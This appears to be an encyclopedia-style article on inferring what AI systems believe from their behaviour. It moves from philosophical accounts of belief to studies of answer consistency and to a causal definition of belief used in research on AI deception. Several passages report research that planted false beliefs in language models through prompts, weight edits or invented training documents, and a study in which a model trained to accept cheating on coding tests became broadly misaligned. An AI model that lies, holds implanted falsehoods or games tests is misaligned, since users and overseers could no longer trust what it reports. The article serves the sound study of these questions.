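# Attributing beliefs to AI systems from their behaviour across varied contexts

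## Belief, behaviour and the systems to which beliefs are attributed

To attribute a belief to an artificial intelligence (AI) system is to say that the system takes something to be true. People casually attribute beliefs to chess programs and navigation apps, and lately to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. As language models have improved, users and the wider public have become much readier to attribute minds to AI systems, an increase that *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) calls striking. The grounds are nearly always behavioural: the system said or did something that would make sense if it held the belief. How good those grounds are depends partly on what a belief is, which philosophers were debating long before chatbots existed.

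Suppose a commuter, Ines, believes that the bridge on her way to work is open. The content of her belief is a proposition, which is something that can be true or false. "The bridge is open" and "die Brücke ist offen" express the same proposition. People can also have other attitudes towards it. One neighbour might hope that the bridge is open, and another might doubt it. *Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025) defines belief as the attitude people have when they regard something as true. This definition doesn't require conscious thought, so Ines still believes that the bridge is open while she is brushing her teeth and thinking about something else.

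Beliefs also vary in strength. A degree of belief is how probable someone takes a proposition to be, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Philosophers usually make the number precise through betting. On the account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), a person's degree of belief equals the most she would pay (on some versions, should pay) for a ticket worth one dollar if the proposition is true and nothing if it is false. If Ines would pay at most 90 cents for a ticket on the bridge, her degree of belief is 0.9. People's psychology doesn't always fit this definition neatly. Somebody who disapproves of gambling will pay nothing, whatever she thinks about the bridge. And someone with one ticket in a huge fair lottery may put her chance of losing at 0.9999 without quite believing that she will lose, yet flatly believe that her son is at school,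 even though she thinks that less probable.

Belief connects with behaviour through dispositions. A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way if certain circumstances arise. Salt is soluble even in the packet, because it would dissolve if someone put it in water. Likewise, Ines, who believes the bridge is open, is disposed to turn left towards it at the junction, to answer yes if a colleague asks whether it is open, and to brake in surprise if she meets a barrier. Most of these dispositions will never show in her behaviour, since, for example, nobody may ever ask her about the bridge. An observer sees only what she does in the few circumstances that arise.

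### What believing consists in

Logical behaviourists, most prominent in the first half of the twentieth century and the 1950s, held that talk about a person's mind is talk about behaviour in other words. Gilbert Ryle is the best known, and Rudolf Carnap and Carl Hempel had similar sympathies. On this view, to say that Ines believes the bridge is open means only that she tends to drive towards it, say yes when asked if it is open, and behave in other related ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* illustrates an odd consequence of the doctrine with someone who turns up on time for a 2pm dental appointment. Her belief about the appointment can't have caused her to arrive, because arriving is part of what the belief amounts to. Roderick Chisholm raised a more damaging objection in 1957, that the behavioural translation always needs another mental term. The patient turns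 up only if she *wants* to be on time, and Ines heads for the bridge only if she wants to get to work. Without such a desire, the belief predicts no particular behaviour. Few philosophers defend logical behaviourism today, but Chisholm's objection is still a problem for every attempt to infer beliefs from behaviour.

Dispositionalists still link belief to behaviour, but they mostly don't try to translate statements about belief into statements about behaviour. Traditionally, they hold that believing a proposition is being disposed to act as though it were true, given whatever else one believes and wants. This fits Ines well enough, but it fits less well a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong and takes care never to show it. To deal with such people, Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, also includes dispositions to have conscious experiences,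 such as surprise at finding no beer in the fridge, and to make cognitive moves, such as concluding that there is beer in the house. Each belief has a stereotype, a cluster of dispositions that people associate with it, and to have the belief is to match the stereotype closely enough. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient. Circumstances can also excuse a failure to match. For example, if speaking would set off a bomb, staying silent about the beer doesn't suggest that someone is unaware of it.

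On this account, believing something is like having a personality trait, and people can have it partway. Schwitzgebel (2022), in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, describes a man who sincerely says that women and men are equally intelligent, and would defend the claim in a debate, but is surprised whenever a woman makes a clever remark in a meeting. Schwitzgebel says the man is in between believing and not believing the claim, and that there is nothing more to report once someone has listed the respects in which he does and doesn't act like an egalitarian. A language model that states one thing and acts on another could be a similar case. If it has no conscious experience, it might also fall short of belief because it lacks all the dispositions that involve such experience. For such systems, Schwitzgebel's *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots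 "Believe"* offers the term "belief*", meaning belief without the conscious part, and predicts that people will come to leave out the asterisk when they speak.

Interpretationism is the view that a system has the beliefs that best predict its behaviour when it is treated as roughly rational. Dennett (1981) gave the classic statement of this view in *True Believers*, which distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one applies physics to its parts. From the design stance, one assumes that it works as its makers intended, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act accordingly. For Dennett, a believer is just "a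 system whose behavior is reliably predictable via the intentional strategy".

This looks too generous. Dennett concedes that a lectern could pass for an agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, since it never moves. He excludes it because the interpretation predicts nothing we couldn't already predict. He treats the thermostat as a degenerate case. It has a few states that work a little like beliefs, but hardly anything makes them about temperature, since the same mechanism attached to other equipment could control the water level in a tank. If it also had a camera that could spot people shivering, some knowledge of geography (such as that Winnipeg is cold in December) and a choice of fuel suppliers, the rival interpretations would no longer fit. Donald Davidson reached a related position by imagining an interpreter who has to work out, from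 the behaviour of someone speaking an unknown language, both what her words mean and what she believes. The interpreter can do this only by charitably assuming that she is mostly right. Both philosophers accepted that two incompatible interpretations might fit the behaviour equally well, and that there may then be no fact about which is correct.

Representationalism is probably the majority view among philosophers of mind. On this view, believing that the bridge is open also requires an internal state that represents the bridge as open and plays the right role, so that the system can use it in reasoning, planning and speech. Jerry Fodor thought such states were sentences in an inner language. Fred Dretske thought they were states whose function is to track some feature of the world. Certain marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's field and, in the northern hemisphere,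 steer them down and away from oxygen-rich surface water, which is toxic to them. Dretske held that the magnets represent the direction of safe water, but that the bacteria have no full-blown beliefs because they lack a connected set of such systems shaped in part by learning. Representationalists, unlike dispositionalists, can also say that the man in the meeting has stored two contradictory representations and believes both. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, calls the underlying picture of storage a cartoon sketch of the mind.

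A thought experiment from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows the practical difference. An alien, Rudolfo, settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. His behaviour and tendencies are perfectly normal by human standards, but nobody knows what is in his head. An interpretationist would say on this evidence alone that he believes a field goal is worth three points. A representationalist would think this very likely, but would accept that examining the inside of his head could show otherwise.

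Logical behaviourists, interpretationists and those dispositionalists who count only behavioural tendencies all hold behaviourist accounts in a broad sense. They think that what a system does or would do fixes its beliefs, with no further condition on its internal workings. For representationalists, behaviour is only evidence of beliefs, though often excellent evidence. Schwitzgebel's view falls in between, since he sets no condition on the internal machinery but does count conscious experience. Even on a behaviourist account, a system's beliefs depend partly on what it *would* do in circumstances that nobody has tried, so a few observed answers are only a sample. People who study AI often decline to choose between these accounts. For example, *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) examines both internal representations and dispositions to act.

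### How a language model answers

A language model is an artificial neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a huge collection of numbers called weights. During training, the developers run the network over vast amounts of text and adjust the weights so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. They then train it further towards the kinds of answer they want. After training, the weights stay fixed in ordinary use.

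A model works from a context, which includes the user's question (the prompt) and any other text it is given, such as the developer's instructions, earlier turns of the conversation or a document. Software splits the context into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The network passes these lists through many layers of arithmetic, and the intermediate results are called activations. Activations depend on the context, while the network's weights are the same for every user. The network then outputs a probability for each token that could come next. The software picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the context and runs the network again, repeating this until the answer is complete. Many models write out some reasoning first, which becomes part of the context for the answer.

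Those output probabilities are probabilities about the next token, not degrees of belief. A model continuing a fairy tale may give "dragon" a probability of 0.95 after "in the cave there lived a", whether or not it believes that dragons exist. If the model has a degree of belief about the bridge, an observer has to infer it from what the model goes on to say and do.

Some systems can do more than talk. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss "language agents", in which software surrounds a language model with files for its observations, goals and plans. In one experiment, several such agents lived in a simulated town called Smallville. One started with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, and it invited the residents and asked what activities they would like. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that this agent is an easy case for an interpretationist, because little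 besides the party connects the day's conversations. The agent's files also contain plain sentences recording what it has observed, which are closer to Fodor's stored sentences than anything yet found in a human brain.

For testing beliefs, the most important feature of language models is that researchers can rerun them from the same starting point. A psychologist can ask Ines whether she would still take the bridge if the toll doubled, or if a stranger had told her it was open. But Ines remembers the last question, guesses what the study is about, tries to be consistent and gets tired, and the psychologist can't return her to the state she was in before the first question. A model with fixed weights carries nothing from one run to the next unless someone puts it in the context. A researcher can therefore restore the original context exactly, change one sentence and compare the answers. She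 can do this thousands of times, repeating each version often enough to distinguish a real difference from random variation in token sampling.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested models in three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Each domain had 500 cases, and each model received 16 different prompts about each case, for a total of 24,000 answers per model. The paper also distinguishes the model, meaning the weights, from an instance, meaning one run of the model, made up of the weights and the text currently in its context, so two instances of one model can contain very different text.

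### Expected utility, causal models and interventions

Chisholm argued that beliefs lead to action only in combination with desires. Decision theorists combine the two by calculating an action's expected utility. They give each possible outcome a number for how good it is (its utility), multiply that number by the degree of belief that the outcome will follow from the action, and add up the results. An agent that maximises expected utility picks the action with the highest total.

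Suppose the bridge route takes Ines 20 minutes if the bridge is open and 60 if it is closed, while the tunnel always takes 30. If her degree of belief that the bridge is open is 0.9, she expects the bridge route to take 24 minutes and should choose it. If her degree of belief is 0.7, she expects it to take 32 minutes and should choose the tunnel.

She switches to the bridge when her degree of belief reaches 0.75. If she cares only about travel time, anyone who sees her choose the bridge can therefore conclude that her degree of belief is at least that high. The conclusion doesn't follow if she also hates tunnels.

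An experimenter can specify the desires in the prompt. In some of Smolin and Wilder's prompts, the model decides whether an event is likely enough to act on when missing it would be *r* times as bad as a false alarm. If the model's degree of belief is *p*, not acting has an expected loss of *p* × *r* and acting has an expected loss of 1 − *p*, so acting is better once *p* exceeds 1/(*r* + 1). In the kidney case, if overlooking the disease is twice as bad as a needless test, the model should order the test when *p* is above 1/3. If it is 19 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1/20. By varying *r* for the same patient, the experimenter can find the point at which the answer flips and use it to estimate the model's degree of belief, at least if the model weighs the two errors as the prompt specifies.

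Expected utility takes the probabilities as given, and a causal model can supply them. A causal model is a set of variables with rules for how each depends on others, which let one compute the effects of changes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an AI system that answers questions about the weather from a station's reports. A small part of its causal model would be as follows.

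The wind turns the station's wind gauge. The gauge determines the figure in the report.

An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value from outside, to see what changes as a result.

Somebody jams the gauge at zero. The report now gives no wind, and the trees go on swaying.

A reading of zero is good reason to think the air is still if the gauge works, but no reason if it is jammed, and the report shows the same figure either way. Telling the two cases apart takes some understanding of what causes what, which a record of how often reports and weather agree doesn't supply. In the example, a capable system that learns of the jam stops repeating "no wind" and relies instead on how windy the place usually is, or on the other measurements. A system that adjusts in this way acts as if it had a causal model of its surroundings, and that model is its world model. Friedl and colleagues stipulate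 that a second station's readings determine whether the system's answers count as correct. If training had rewarded the system merely for matching the report, "no wind" would still have been the right answer, whatever the system believed about the wind.

Experimenters also intervene on a single variable by changing one sentence of a prompt, leaving the rest alone, and rerunning the model to see what in its output depended on that sentence.

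### What hangs on getting it right

A navigation assistant tells Ines that a bridge is open when it is closed, and she loses 40 minutes. The assistant made a mistake if it believed the bridge was open, but lied if it believed the bridge was closed and meant to mislead her. Its words and their effect on her are the same in both cases. The assistant would also be dishonest if it said the bridge was open while believing it was closed, even if the bridge was in fact open and the statement was true. Friedl and colleagues accordingly define an honest system as one that accurately reports its beliefs, and distinguish this from truthfulness.

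Smolin and Wilder point out that deception requires *knowingly* misleading someone, so checking a model's statements against the facts will not reveal whether it lies. They give the example of MASK, a published test for lying in language models, whose design assumes that the models have beliefs which questioning can bring out. A test that gets those beliefs wrong will record an ignorant model as lying or a lying model as ignorant.

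## How varied circumstances show what a system believes

A test for lying needs a rule for inferring what a system believes from what it does. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett worked on such a rule for nearly thirty years, with animals in mind. *Preface of second edition of Rationality* (Bennett, 1986) traces the work to 1963, when he wondered why an amoeba that moves away from a drop of acid doesn't thereby show that it thinks there is acid behind it, and had no answer. His book *Rationality* (1964) gave a partial answer, which was that whether a pattern of behaviour justifies attributing a thought involving some concept depends partly on whether we need that concept to describe the pattern. He developed this further in *Linguistic Behaviour* (1976). The plainest version is in *How to read minds in behavior* (Bennett, 1991), a chapter for people who study animals.

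### From a single call to a belief

An animal screams as an eagle passes overhead. It may be warning its companions, or it may simply be reacting to a dark shape against the sky. Bennett also offers a deliberately absurd explanation, that the animal wants to eat the eagle and thinks the scream will make the eagle fall dead. All three explanations fit, because we can make almost any belief fit the behaviour by changing the desire we attribute with it. We can interpret a single episode only by guessing what the animal would do on other occasions, so Bennett starts from a long series of episodes.

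Suppose the animal makes the same noise whenever it sees a clear sky with a black patch that is near the middle and fills at least 1% of its view. Two explanations fit every episode so far. The animal may be following a stimulus-response rule, where that sight triggers that noise by instinct or habit. Or it may want its group to be safe, think it sees a predator, and call to warn the others.

An observer can tell the two explanations apart by changing the circumstances. She first keeps the patch and varies everything else. If the call still comes, that supports the stimulus-response rule. She then looks for other things that produce the call and finds, say, that a rustle in the grass, the smell of cat, a fresh paw print and dozens of other things do. Each could have its own rule, but the longer the list gets, the stronger the case for a single explanation.

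Bennett sees three ways this can turn out. There may be no single explanation, in which case the animal has a great many triggers. The observer may discover that a faint smell or a high-pitched sound was present every time, so that one stimulus-response rule covers all the calls. Or the occasions may share no sight, sound or smell, only the fact that each gives the animal evidence that there is a predator nearby. In that case, nobody can say when the animal calls without using the proposition "there is a predator nearby". Bennett thinks this entitles us to use the proposition to explain the call, by saying that the animal thinks there is a predator nearby. The argument therefore gives both a reason to attribute a belief and the content of that belief.

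The proposition needn't be true every time. Bennett (1990), in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, allows for mistakes by including environments that merely seem, to the animal's senses, like ones where the proposition is true. An animal that screams at a kite is behaving as it would if the kite were a hawk. One unchanging call is enough if the things that prompt it vary in the right way for the animal. Bennett points out in *Folk-Psychological Explanations* that scenes that look different to us are one kind of stimulus if the animal detects the same smell in all of them.

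By this standard Dennett's thermostat has no beliefs, because a single rule about when its switch opens and closes covers everything it does. Bennett would say the same of a chameleon if a single simple mechanism turned out to link a fly's position to the movement of the chameleon's tongue. He accepts that many cases lie in between.

A proposition may also fit all the past episodes by luck. Bennett imagines a man, Joe, who hates about forty cities, each for a different reason. By coincidence, they are exactly the cities he knows that have a ward system of government. It is true that Joe hates every city he knows with a ward system, but this gives no reason to expect him to hate the next one he comes across. An attribution of belief has to predict responses to clues that nobody has tried yet. With animals it usually can, because evolution and learning tend to preserve mechanisms that serve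 the same goal, so once we have seen some of them we can expect others.

### The case against always preferring the lower explanation

People who study animal behaviour have often followed the rule that one shouldn't credit an animal with a mental state, or with a more sophisticated one, if something "lower" would explain what it does. Bennett still accepted this rule in 1990, but by 1991 he had decided that it reflected no deep truth.

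Bennett argues that when two explanations predict different behaviour, we should check which behaviour occurs. The rule is then a guess about what we will find. It is often a good guess, because "on our planet most mentality happens to be fairly low-level", but it may be a bad one for human infants, and possibly for chimpanzees.

If the two explanations predict exactly the same behaviour, the rule tends to give the right verdict for the wrong reason. Suppose an animal has the concepts of one, two and three, and can tell when two groups are equal in number. Someone might credit it with the concept of four, plus an obstacle that stops it from using that concept except when comparing a group of four with other groups. We should reject this explanation because nothing supports adding either the concept or the obstacle. If a good theory of the animal's thinking implied that the concept of four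 comes along with the first three, and that such obstacles are common, we should accept the explanation, however "high" it is.

We can test the claim that a language model is "only matching patterns", though people often treat it as the default explanation of whatever a model does. The claim may well be right for a given model and a given fact. If it is, the model should fail when the pattern changes but the fact doesn't.

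Bennett's approach also applies to lying, since a liar wants someone else to believe something. The monkey may have called because it wanted the others to think there was a leopard nearby, or only because it wanted them up a tree. To distinguish these, Bennett looks for calls that lead the others to run, freeze, dig or climb according to their situation. He decides that even this isn't enough, because all these responses keep the others from being eaten, and the caller may want only that. So he invents an object, the Quark, which the animals can eat, shelter under or use to crack coconuts. If an animal's calls bring the others to Quarks whatever they are going to do with them, the simplest account is that it wants them to think there is a Quark nearby. Bennett suspects that no non-human animal will meet this standard. One could likewise ask whether a navigation assistant that misled Ines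 wanted her to believe that the bridge was open or only wanted her to turn left.

### What to vary in a language model

Bennett deliberately left language out of his account because he thought we can recognise noises as language only if we can find out independently what the speaker thinks and wants. Most of a language model's output is language, so anyone who applies his argument to one has to assume that its words mean what they mean when people use them. The stimuli also differ, since a model takes in tokens. The counterpart of a hidden smell is a word or quirk of phrasing that all the prompts share.

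Suppose a navigation assistant has the morning's traffic report in its context and says yes when Ines asks whether the bridge is open. Many things could explain this single answer. The table lists changes an experimenter could make while keeping the report the same.

| What changes | Example | What it rules out if the behaviour still fits "the bridge is open" |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Can I drive across the bridge today?" | A response to one particular string of words |
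| The answer that fits | "Is the bridge closed?" | A habit of saying yes |
| Surrounding text | An irrelevant remark about bridges comes before the question | A response to cues around the question |
| Language | "Ist die Brücke offen?" | A link between English words only |
| Task | Correct the errors in a leaflet that says the bridge is closed | A habit that belongs to answering questions |
| Whether anyone asks | Plan the quickest route to work | A readiness to state the fact without using it |

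The behaviour should also change if the report changes. If it doesn't, the assistant may just treat every bridge as open. The last row probably matters most to a dispositionalist, because planning a route is much closer to acting on a belief than saying yes is. Failures also need interpreting, since an assistant that answers correctly in English but wrongly in German may believe that the bridge is open and have poor German.

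### Wording and entailment

Researchers had already measured whether models answer paraphrased questions consistently. In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) used such measurements to test for belief. Their models were very small by today's standards, with about 100 million weights. The models gave the same answer to paired paraphrases, such as "Player Ali Kanaan plays for what team?" and "What team is Ali Kanaan associated with?", 69.5% of the time. On a second set of facts, from the database Wikidata, their answers matched 25.8% of the time.

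Hase and colleagues also tested entailment, where the truth of one claim guarantees the truth of another. For example, if a viper is a vertebrate, then it has a brain. When the models were right about the first kind of claim, they were right about the second 85.6% of the time, which could mean that they inferred the second from the first. A model that makes this inference should also deny that vipers are vertebrates if it denies that they have brains, but the models were consistent in this way only 16.5% of the time.

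A model that judges each sentence separately, and is usually right, could produce both figures. It will mostly say that vipers have brains, and when it wrongly says they don't, it will still usually call them vertebrates. The high score was therefore at least partly due to accuracy, and the low one suggests that no single belief about vipers lay behind both answers. Hase and colleagues also adjusted the weights to reverse one answer at a time and recorded which other answers changed with it. They could see no pattern in these connections. They concluded that the models had belief-like qualities only to a limited extent.

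Larger models answer more consistently, but rewording a question can still change their answers. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), Faghih, Cheng and colleagues gave 13 models factual questions and maths problems in several wordings, with random sampling turned off so that only the wording could affect the answers. Human checkers judged 92 to 98% of the paraphrases to be exactly equivalent. The least consistent models gave conflicting results on 47% of the sets of paraphrases. Overall accuracy barely changed with the wording, because rewording lost about as many correct answers as it gained. On school maths problems, conflicts fell steadily with size within the Qwen 3 family, from 48% of sets for the smallest model to 16% for the largest. Letting these models reason at length before answering also reduced conflicts.

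OpenAI's GPT-4.1 produced conflicts in 30% of sets about obscure facts and 21% of sets about common misconceptions. These figures don't directly measure contradictory beliefs, because Faghih and colleagues graded factual answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A model that answers one wording and declines another counts as conflicting, although it hasn't contradicted itself, while two different wrong answers count as agreement. The newest models in the study date from 2025, and the trend with size and reasoning suggests that the strongest models of late 2026 would be more consistent. Smolin and Wilder could predict highly capable models' responses to new prompts from a single inferred degree of belief.

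Another way to unsettle an answer is to put something irrelevant before the question. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) did this with 26 models in *Is This Your Final Answer?*. In one prompt, they remarked that an artist might release an EP during any year of their career, then asked which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019. The remark doesn't help with the question, so a model that knows the answer should ignore it. On obscure factual questions, a randomly chosen right answer was steadier than a randomly chosen wrong one about 82% of the time. The models' reported confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Wu and colleagues compared all 26 models on a set of school statistics questions, and newer models were generally steadier than older ones.

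### The same fact in another language

Translation changes almost every token but keeps the proposition the same, so it comes closest to Bennett's case of occasions that share no sight, sound or smell. Models do worse across languages than their English answers suggest. In *PolyFact*, von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) built a set of 60,000 facts in 12 languages to study why models that learned mostly from English often fail to express in other languages what they have learned. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) reports that the factual answers of four recent models, from Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and Meta, were "systematically unstable" across languages.

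Developers can train models to agree across languages, which makes that agreement a less reliable sign of belief. The method that raised consistency most in von Rad and colleagues' comparison brought no comparable gain when models had to answer in their own words. As with Joe and his cities, the model's answers agree, but this gives little reason to expect agreement in a format the training didn't cover.

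Agreement also partly reflects accuracy. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) points out that a perfectly accurate model agrees with itself perfectly, so agreement may rise because a model knows more. The paper therefore treats pairs of answers separately according to whether both, one or neither is right. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) raises the opposite worry, that a model could get credit for agreeing with itself when it is wrong in two languages. Its score therefore includes only claims that the model gets right in English, and measures how many of them it also gets right in translation.

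Consistent wrong answers are some of the best evidence for attributing beliefs, even though it makes sense to disregard them when judging a fact-checker. If a model names the same wrong city as a country's capital in twelve languages, accuracy can't explain the agreement, and the model is an excellent candidate for having a false belief.

### Asking about a fact and needing it

Testing whether a model uses a fact that nobody has mentioned is easier when the researchers know in advance which fact to look for. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) therefore took 24 falsehoods, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F), and tried three ways of making a language model believe each one. They asserted it persuasively in the prompt, edited the weights that seemed to store the true fact, or trained the model further on 40,000 invented documents,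 such as articles and textbook pages, that took the falsehood for granted.

The researchers then gave the models tasks in which the temperature mattered but the prompt didn't ask about it. The models had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety procedures for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment, which depends on how fast the ovens wear out. The models with edited weights mostly failed to use the false fact in these tasks. Their edits had often changed only one aspect or consequence of the fact, which is more like a trigger than a belief. The prompted models and those trained on the invented documents used the false fact widely, except when it was blatantly absurd.

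Telling a model something and training it on documents look equally good until the model is challenged. Slocum and colleagues challenged models with a prompt that warned them that their training had included something false and told them to "answer according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught". In another test, a second model argued against the false fact over four turns. Prompted models often gave up the false fact, while document-trained models mostly kept asserting it and sometimes tried to persuade the other model.

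Even some of these behaved like Schwitzgebel's man in the meeting. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law (the true law is inverse square) used the false law to solve physics problems, but called it an error when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. If the experimenters had tested the model only on physics problems, they would have credited it with a belief that its other behaviour doesn't support.

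### The imitation objection

Language models learn from text that people wrote, much of it about things they believed. Someone could therefore accept that a model's answers are consistent, but argue that the model is reproducing what people would write in that kind of text rather than relying on the proposition itself. People who think the bridge is open answer "yes" to one question and "ja" to another, and give directions that go left at the junction. A good enough imitator would pass every test in the table without believing that the bridge is open.

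Tracking what people who believe a proposition would write in any number of situations takes at least as much sophistication as tracking the proposition itself. The explanation that a model is continuing text is therefore less simple than it appears, and it would lose on simplicity alone. But a theory of how the system works can justify extra complexity, as in Bennett's example of the concept of four, and the theory here is strong because developers do train these models to continue text. Researchers can make progress by finding circumstances in which the evidence supports one answer and the text one would expect to see gives another.

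TruthfulQA is a set of questions that many people get wrong, so a model that merely imitates what people commonly say should repeat their mistakes. In tests by Faghih and colleagues, Llama 3 8B, a small 2024 model, answered 29% of the questions correctly, the older GPT-3.5 answered 52%, and GPT-4.1 answered 76%. Such imitation therefore seems a poor explanation of the better models' answers. The results don't rule it out, though, because plenty of text corrects popular errors and developers train models to give true answers.

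Wu and colleagues found questions that many models consistently get wrong despite distracting remarks, and suggest that the models may have picked up common misconceptions in training. This doesn't favour either side, since people also get false beliefs from books.

A more telling experiment would keep the evidence fixed and change who seems to be writing. Ines's request for a route could be written in the style of a forum whose members are always wrong about traffic, with the official report still in the context and nothing in the request calling for a joke or a story. If the assistant now sends her to the tunnel, it is following the apparent writer rather than the report. The reverse experiment would keep the style fixed and supply evidence that no author has ever had, such as this morning's reading from a sensor on the bridge, in a task that takes several steps of reasoning to get from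 the reading to the action. An imitator that relies on familiar passages should do badly at this. The bakery's maintenance budget is roughly this kind of test, although the invented documents may have covered some of the consequences.

Another test is to invite the model to stop pretending, as Slocum and colleagues did when they warned models about false training. The prompted models readily abandoned the planted fact, which suggests that they had been playing along. Holding firm is weaker evidence of belief, because a model that is pretending may keep up the pretence. Giving way doesn't prove disbelief, since sincere people sometimes defer to a confident opponent.

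In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to treat any fact in a marked part of its prompt as its own knowledge, rather than play the role of a model that believes it. They measured how often the model acted on the fact without mentioning the prompt as its source. The original model, the small Qwen3-8B, did so 9% of the time on simple questions, because when it went along with a planted fact it nearly always cited the prompt. After training on documents about ten thousand other facts, it did so 86% of the time for facts it had not been trained on. It also invented supporting details and dismissed the truth as out of date. However, it was still easier to talk out of a planted fact than a model trained only on documents about that fact.

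Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt. The score rose further, but the model's silence about the prompt became much weaker evidence of belief, because a model merely following the prompt would now not mention it either. They concluded that behavioural tests can't show whether a model believes a fact or has learned to follow it, and examined its internal activations instead.

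Researchers can also vary what a system learns next. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a model on documents that presented cheating on coding tests as acceptable. The model passed direct, indirect and adversarial tests for believing this. Yet when it later learned to cheat, it became broadly misaligned, as if it still associated cheating with bad conduct.

A defender of the imitation account can always reply that perhaps the model imitates an ideally careful writer, one who takes in every new piece of evidence, ignores irrelevant context and acts on what the evidence implies. That writer would behave just as a believer would, so varying the circumstances could not show which account is right. A behaviourist about belief would then see nothing left to disagree about, but a representationalist would want to know how the system produces the behaviour. In a similar case, Bennett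 imagined discovering that an animal's whole pattern of calls came from thousands of different though interrelated mechanisms, one for each kind of occasion, with no single item in its brain responsible for the pattern. (A machine that answers from a stored table is a starker case.) He left open whether we would still say that the animal believed there was a predator nearby, though he wrote that he was sometimes strongly inclined to answer "Why not?"

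## A causal test: does the system act as if it had observed the fact?

Bennett's argument shows an observer what to vary, but it gives no exact rule for when a system believes something on a particular occasion. Francis Rhys Ward, Francesca Toni, Francesco Belardinelli and Tom Everitt proposed one in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), as part of a definition of deception for AI systems. As Sahbane, Ward and Åslund restate the rule in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023), a system believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that it is false.

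Suppose Ines turns left towards the bridge. She would also have turned left if she had looked out of her window and seen cars crossing it, but she would have gone to the tunnel if she had seen a barrier. She therefore believes that the bridge is open. The condition about the barrier excludes cases like a driver who turns left every morning to stop at a bakery. He would turn left whether he had seen that the bridge was open or that it was closed, so his turning left is no evidence of what he believes about the bridge.

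### The formal version

The formal version uses a structural causal game, a causal model that includes people or systems making choices. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) gives the background to these models. They contain three kinds of variable. Chance variables describe the world (whether the bridge is open), decision variables are choices (left or right at the junction), and utility variables measure how well things turn out for someone (minutes saved). Arrows show which variables depend on which. An arrow from a variable into a decision is called an information link, and it means that whoever is choosing can see the variable first. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing, given what it sees.

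A setting is one way that all the chance events in the game could turn out. Once we know the setting and everyone's policies, each variable has exactly one value. For a setting *e* and a proposition φ, we can then compare three choices by the same agent:

- *D*(*e*) is what it does in that setting.
- *D*⁺(*e*) is what it would do there if it observed that φ is true.
- *D*⁻(*e*) is what it would do there if it observed that φ is false.

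The agent *responds to* φ if *D*⁺(*e*) and *D*⁻(*e*) differ. It *accepts* φ if *D*(*e*) = *D*⁺(*e*). It believes φ if it does both.

To find *D*⁺ and *D*⁻, one adds an information link from φ to the decision and works out what the agent would do with the extra information. This makes sense only for systems that adapt, so Sahbane and colleagues apply the definition to agents, meaning systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A simple thermostat doesn't qualify, because it would keep switching at the same temperatures if someone wired it to a cooler instead of a heater.

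Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, adopt the definition and point out, among other consequences, that it distinguishes disbelief from ignorance. Suppose Ines can also ring a colleague who lives by the river. If she heads for the tunnel, as she would have done after seeing a barrier, she disbelieves that the bridge is open. If she rings, she is ignorant, since seeing the bridge would have made the call pointless. The test can detect ignorance only if there is a third option like this. With only two routes and no randomness, anyone whose choice depends on the bridge will count as believing either that it is open or that it is closed.

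It also follows that an agent can't believe both φ and its opposite. Its choice would have to match both *D*⁺ and *D*⁻, but an agent that responds to φ chooses differently in those two cases. If an agent doesn't respond to φ, we can't tell from its behaviour whether it believes φ. The bakery customer, for example, may know that the bridge is closed.

### A war game

Sahbane and colleagues illustrate the definition with a small war game. A signaller, which is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, knows its strength and chooses whether to defend or retreat. An opponent sees this choice, but not the signaller's strength, and decides whether to attack. The opponent scores 1 for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. The signaller scores 2 if it avoids an attack, plus 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak.

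In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its policy alone, the signaller always defends and the opponent attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak signaller that defends gives up 1 point and keeps 2. Since every signaller defends, the opponent learns nothing from seeing a defence, so it leaves the signaller alone, which is the right choice nine times out of ten.

In one setting, the signaller is weak but the opponent doesn't attack. The opponent also wouldn't have attacked if it had observed that the signaller was strong, but it would have attacked if it had observed that the signaller was weak. The opponent therefore falsely believes that the signaller is strong.

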